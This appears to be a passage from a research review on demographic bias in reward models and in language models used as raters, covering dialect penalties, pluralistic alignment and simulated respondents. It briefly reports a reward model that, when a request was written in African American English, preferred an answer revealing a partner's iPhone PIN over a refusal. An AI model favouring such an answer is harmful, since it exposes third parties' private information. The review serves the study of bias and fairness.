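Another way to find out whose judgements survive is to examine finished reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open ones on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. A reward model does not answer a survey, but it can score each possible answer. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

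She then compared these shares with those of people in 60 demographic groups:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

If a reward model gives "yes" a share of 0.7 and half of a group says yes, their alignment on that question is 0.8.

Alignment with respondents as a whole depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions drawn from the PRISM data. Some of this range may reflect how widely each model spreads its scores, which changes each answer's share even if the order of the answers stays the same.

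The ranking of groups was more consistent. On the American survey questions, the reward models tended to match people from the South and people with less formal education best, which counts against the assumption that preference training always favours educated liberals. The models agreed strongly on the ranking of income groups, with a correlation of 0.91, but only weakly on ethnic groups, at 0.3, so the study doesn't identify one ethnic group that reward models in general favour. Several models also rewarded stereotyped answers, though the stereotypes differed between models. Elle found no evidence that asking a model to take a particular group's view removed the biases.

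In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English (AAE). They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite them in AAE. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE than in mainstream White English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal, but in AAE it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

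Every model also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than the AAE version. But the rewriting software follows fixed rules, and AAE speakers who checked part of its output rated it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given lower scores because the text was awkward. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of human-written AAE texts and human translations, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. That test also had a weakness, since it gave the models texts without any prompt. The evidence is therefore fairly good that these reward models work less well on AAE, but mixed on whether they score text lower for being in AAE.

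The reward models also tended to favour replies in mainstream English when the user had written in AAE. Some AAE speakers may want such replies and others may find them cold, so developers would have to ask them. Companies rarely release the reward models behind their main products, and neither study can show whether those models have the same problem.

### Preferences that no answer offers

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose two answers about the racial wealth gap both open with slavery, and a rater thinks the answer should start with earnings. The rater will pick one anyway, perhaps for its clearer style, and the preference data will not show the disagreement, even if more raters with the same opinion are added.

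Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how common this problem is. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. Three were written to differ in values, and the fourth was the usual answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

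The main analysis used two dimensions from a long-running international survey of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models, and nearly all the English ones leaned secular and towards autonomy. Their range covered the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

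To collect preference data, developers usually have a model write several answers independently. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four such answers included a traditional one, and 30 percent included one that stressed security. Zhang and colleagues instead told a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. When they tried to train models towards each kind of value, this instruction also worked better than collecting answers from 21 different models or using PRISM's existing answers.

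They used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so other researchers can try different rules for aggregating the judgments. Participants also explained their choices in 44 percent of cases, which could help researchers tell considered objections from careless choices.

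The study did not test answers about race, and it used an AI model to classify the values in the other models' answers. Its main point doesn't depend on those details, because it applies to any preference data. It also helps both sides of the argument about neutrality, since a conservative who finds every answer too progressive and a Black rater who finds every answer too distant have the same problem. On factual questions, however, diverse answers should not include false ones, because raters might then choose a popular mistake about *Shelley v. Kraemer*.

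### Noise, harmful views and conflicting groups

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. If ten of the 87 outsiders in the example clicked at random, about five of the outsiders' 20 votes for "offensive" would mean nothing, but a soft label would still count them as opinions. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Eve Fleisig and colleagues accept that methods that keep disagreement will have limited use unless developers can also remove bad ratings. They recommend checks that do not depend on whether a rater agrees with the others, such as showing raters the same item twice or including a few items on which no reasonable person could disagree.

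Such checks can still remove honest answers. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, some for giving the same rating on all five qualities. But their results show that people sometimes see an answer as both emotionally aware and toxic.

A model can also predict disagreement where raters had none. Every rater who saw one Gab post saying it was OK to be a Nazi labelled it hate speech, but the multi-task model of Mostafazadeh Davani and her coauthors predicted that only 44 percent would.

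A more serious objection is that keeping every view also keeps harmful ones. Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs see less racism in anti-Black posts, and their ratings count as much as anyone else's in a soft label. Fleisig and colleagues reply that every rating task already has limits on acceptable disagreement, and that developers should state them. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for offensive speech, and supporters of neutrality may suspect that developers will set them to exclude conservatives, though written limits at least give critics something specific to challenge.

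The same reasoning applies to expertise. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from democratic to expert-driven rating, and think the choice should depend on the task. Averaging untrained people's opinions is the wrong way to assess an equation for kidney function, but every member of a community should have a say in its rules on insults. Giving each user a personal model does not avoid the choice, because someone who falsely believes that Black people have thicker skin would get a model that repeats the error.

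Sometimes two groups want opposite things, and no formula can satisfy both. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a written answer can accommodate more preferences than a label can. If one rater wants an answer without prejudice and another wants a short one, a short answer without prejudice will satisfy both. A filter can't combine preferences this way because it must either remove a post or leave it up.

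In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment, which means training or steering models to reflect several groups' values instead of one averaged set. They separate three aims that researchers often confuse. A model can present the range of views people hold, which on the wealth gap would mean explaining both the historical and the earnings accounts. It can answer from a particular perspective when asked, which would mean arguing for one of those accounts. Or it can give each answer as often as people in some population would, for example by giving each account as often as Americans do.

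A model that changes its answer when told to speak as a Black American may only be repeating a stereotype, so Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to compare its answers with those Black Americans give. They also recommend including questions that different groups answer similarly, to catch models that exaggerate differences.

Matching the public as a whole can hide large errors about a group. The overall share of raters who call the post offensive is a weighted average of the two groups' shares:

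0.13 × 0.85 + 0.87 × 0.23 = 0.31

A model that predicted 31 percent for both groups would match the overall figure, but it would be wrong by 54 percentage points about the targeted group and by 8 about everyone else. Checking each group separately would reveal this if enough members of each group took part. The targeted group's figure of 85 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 13 people.

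Wu and Bodhwani included only 29 of the 70 works in their main comparison, because the rest did not state clearly enough both an aim and a group of real people to measure it against. Four of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views people hold, but none did so for a particular country or demographic group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore found no direct test of whether a model presents the range of views that Black Americans, for instance, hold about the wealth gap.

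Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish describing opinion from deciding what to do about it. The soft label of 0.31 is an estimate of what these raters think. Giving half of a jury's seats to 13 percent of them is a deliberate departure from that estimate, so the jury's 54 percent should not be reported as public opinion. A developer who wants to defend the jury has to rely on the arguments for community experts, which the formula does not strengthen.

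## Whether language models can stand in for human raters

Jury learning counts votes predicted from thousands of people's past ratings. Many developers now skip human raters and ask a general-purpose language model for the rating. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards having people merely check labels proposed by a model. They warn that the proposed label sways the person checking it, an effect known as anchoring, and that new models may learn from data that earlier models approved.

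A developer who carefully chooses a panel of human raters therefore gains little if a model does most of the rating by a different standard. The panel affects the finished system only if that model reproduces the panel's judgements or is trained on them.

### Three ways to get a rating from a model

Suppose a developer wants a score from 0 to 4 for how harmful the remark "You're so articulate" is. There are three common methods:

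- **Model as judge:** the developer gives the model the rating guidelines and the remark, and asks for a score.
- **Demographic prompting:** the developer also tells the model to answer as, say, a Black woman in her thirties.
- **Examples:** the prompt also includes scores that members of the group gave to other remarks.

The model can return one score or a probability for each possible score. If half of a group would choose 0 and half would choose 4, probabilities can show the split, while a model that always returns 2 gets the group's average right but matches none of its members.

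### Whose judgement a model gives by default

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on 7,210 texts. In earlier studies, 971 people had rated these texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on five-point scales. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with the spread of ratings from each group:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings would have to move to match) / 4

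When the prompt named no group, most of the instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests, as chatbots are) matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap between how well the models matched White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. The models matched men and women about equally well.

A model's judgement can also depend on the dialect of the text. Törnberg's study, which found the large penalty for African American English (AAE) in self-introductions, also tested its 19 models on 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation. On average, the models were 9 percentage points more likely to call the AAE version toxic and 15 points more likely to say it expressed anger.

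The part of the study on names was much larger, with about four million judgements on 39 questions, but only 116 of its 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant. The models were about 4 points more likely to call people with Asian names intelligent and about 4 points less likely to call them confident.

Törnberg did not compare the models with human raters, so the study can't show whether replacing people with models would make the labels more or less biased. Some people also rate AAE as more offensive, as Sap and colleagues found among conservatives. Törnberg warns that the usual safeguard, checking a small sample of a model's labels against human ones, would probably miss the models' biases.

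Rastogi and colleagues compared the human ratings in DIVE, their dataset of AI-generated images, with those of two ready-made safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. Both classifiers missed many of the biased images that DIVE's raters considered harmful. So did human raters trained in a safety policy, which suggests that part of the problem is how safety policies define harm.

### Which raters the models resemble

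Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for the groups whose judgements are closest to a model's. They used four small models and four datasets of posts rated for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or unacceptability. Their method has four steps:

1. They calculate how far each person's label departs from what the model predicts.
2. They summarise each person's mismatches in three numbers, the quartiles.
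3. They summarise the model in the same way, using only posts where its label matched no human label. They call these "ghost predictions".
4. They rank the people in one dataset by similarity to the model, and count how many members of each group fall in the closest quarter.

If group membership made no difference, about 25 percent of each group would fall in that quarter. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the other three datasets, the figure was about 22 percent for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and about 29 percent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. All four models gave nearly the same result, which Lai and colleagues attribute to a shared bias in pretraining texts.

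That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. About 37 of the 169 men in the first group fell in the closest quarter, when 42 would be expected, and chance could easily produce that difference. The agreement between models adds little evidence because all four ranked the same people. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the people, the pattern changed from model to model.

They also found that the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in labels that no person had chosen. A developer who has people review only a model's low-confidence labels could therefore miss some of its strangest ones.

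### Telling a model whose view to take

Rastogi and colleagues tested demographic prompting on DIVE with a Gemma model of 4 billion parameters. They gave it a separate prompt for each of the dataset's 30 demographic groups, and compared its scores with those of people in the same group. Leaving ties aside, their measure works as follows:

rank correlation = (pairs of images in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

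The average correlation was 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. If the model and a rater each judged which of two images was more harmful, they would agree about 62 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.23 and 51 percent at 0.024, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Even this improvement may have little to do with demographics, because the prompts that named a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the prompt without a group didn't explain which end of the scale meant safe. Adding examples of human ratings brought no further improvement on average.

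Even an excellent model could not have come close to 1, because DIVE has about one rating per image from each of the 30 groups and its raters often disagreed. The researchers also acknowledge that their model was small.

Occhipinti and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, because their prompts differed only in the rater profile. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a White rater moved its ratings slightly closer to those of White raters. When told to answer as a Black rater, the model moved further from Black raters, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. The shift for offensiveness is equivalent to moving about 30 percent of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

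The models seem to have exaggerated how easily some groups take offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.05 higher than raters in general, but naming a Black rater in the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.08. Women's ratings were close to everyone else's, yet naming a woman raised the models' scores by 0.04. Larger models matched people better overall, but a profile did not help them more than it helped smaller models.

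Maurer and colleagues found no reliable effect of race in the same offensiveness ratings. If they are right, race made little real difference to the ratings, and these figures understate how much the models exaggerated it.

### Misportrayal and flattening

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) examined what models write when prompted to answer as members of a group. The study, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, involved 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' resembled.

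One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

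Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a writer who isn't blind. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers closer to what Black participants had written.

The models also flattened groups, meaning their answers varied less than people's. Over 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to take only three of the five possible positions. Making the models' word choices more random turned their answers into nonsense before the answers varied as much as people's. A developer who simulates 100 Black raters this way may get one opinion repeated 100 times and mistake it for agreement among Black people.

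The study's evidence against using models as raters is weaker than its title suggests. When the models judged whether a post was toxic, their answers were no closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to the group's own answers. Wang and colleagues accept that it may be permissible to replace people in some labelling tasks, for example when labelling by hand would cost too much.

### The case for automated raters

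DIVE shows why developers want an alternative to human raters. Rastogi and colleagues paid each participant $22.50, so the 637 people in the main analysis cost more than $14,000 for 1,000 images, and a company may need ratings for millions. Using a model also avoids distressing raters. DIVE included 300 sexually explicit and 250 violent image requests, and its designers hid each picture until the rater chose to see it.

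In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared these estimates with the judgements of at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. A single estimate from a model was more accurate than one from a person, even a member of the group, and about as accurate as one based on asking three to five women what they thought.

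A panel of three to five people is an easy standard to meet. If 30 percent of women would call a comment toxic, a random sample of four women would typically miss that figure by about 23 percentage points. But many developers use panels of this size, so the finding is still useful in practice.

The models' advantage shrinks for the groups that are hardest to recruit. In a second dataset, the error of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, grew as groups became narrower and was larger for Black raters than for White raters. Amin and colleagues had no human estimates for that dataset, so they could not test whether Black people would have done better. People did beat most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting models reason first sometimes made their estimates worse, because they applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people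 would say.

Stronger models have done well on opinion surveys, but only when given some survey results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested how well eleven GPT and Claude models could estimate the answers of 20 groups, such as women or younger voters. Without any survey results, the models' estimates were as accurate as asking between 6 and 27 real members of a group. Assuming that every group had answered like the whole sample was as accurate as asking 15.

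When the researchers put the survey's real overall result in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates went from being as accurate as a survey of 27 people to being as accurate as a survey of 163. If opinion in a group is evenly split, that cuts the margin of error from about 19 percentage points to 8. Most of the gain came from simple arithmetic, since a model that overestimates support in the whole population usually overestimates it in each group too. But researchers still have to survey real people to get the overall result.

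Predicting individuals' answers is harder. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four models predicted answers to an American survey no better than a simple lookup based on a person's demographics. On an international survey of values, they were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human choices and opinions. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41 on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely and 100 is a perfect match with the group's answers. Instruction tuning improved predictions when people largely agreed but made them worse when people were divided, as they are on many questions about race.

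The table shows how far these studies cover current models.

| Study | Models tested | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all from 2023 | Written answers, including on toxicity |
| Rastogi and colleagues | One Gemma model, 4 billion parameters | Harm in images |
| Hu and colleagues | 45 models, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Choices and opinions |
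| Törnberg | 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Judgements of people and messages |
| Lai and colleagues | Four open models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Harmful posts |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 23 open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | Offensiveness, politeness, intimacy |
| *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* | Eleven models, including Claude Fable 5.2 | Opinion surveys |

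Only the survey study used models from late 2026, and none of these studies tested whether models that recent can predict how Black raters would judge harm. The findings that smaller models fail at this may therefore already be out of date. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, using a larger model did not by itself fix demographic prompting, but their largest model was far from the strongest available.

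### Correcting a model with a small human panel

A developer does not have to choose between people and models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) treats a model's ratings as imperfect substitutes and uses human ratings to correct them. A simple version of this idea is:

corrected rate = model's rate on all answers + (people's rate on a sample − model's rate on the same sample)

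Suppose a model labels 20 percent of 10,000 answers harmful. Black raters judge a random sample of 300 and label 30 percent harmful, while the model labels 22 percent of the same sample harmful. Adding this 8-point difference to the model's original 20 percent gives a corrected estimate of 28 percent for all 10,000 answers.

This corrects the average but doesn't identify which of the other answers the model got wrong. It also requires a new human sample for each group, though a much smaller one than rating everything would take. The paper tested gender, age and education, so its results don't show how well the correction works for race.

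### A forecast gives nobody a say

If a future model could predict Black raters' scores perfectly, the argument from knowledge would give developers little reason to hire people for routine scoring. The argument from fairness would be unaffected, because predicting people's views doesn't replace giving them a say, just as accurate polls don't entitle a government to cancel an election.

*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that people who take part in developing AI should help set the agenda, influence the work and have ways to object. Simulating a group's answers gives its members none of these powers. It would rank below consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because nobody has asked the group anything. Amin and colleagues, who make the strongest case for automated estimates, accept that some decisions call for the people affected to judge for themselves.

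A developer could reply that replacing ordinary raters mostly takes away income, since they have no influence over the guidelines anyway. More is lost when raters can explain their answers. DIVE's raters could answer "unsure", skip an image or write a comment, and they left 5,372 comments. The Gemma model's prompt required a number from 0 to 4 and a reason, with no option to abstain.

Wang and colleagues cite a warning by Geddes that once prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome. But people can also consent to automation. A community panel could write the guidelines, choose to let a model rate the most abusive images, and keep the right to check its ratings and withdraw consent.
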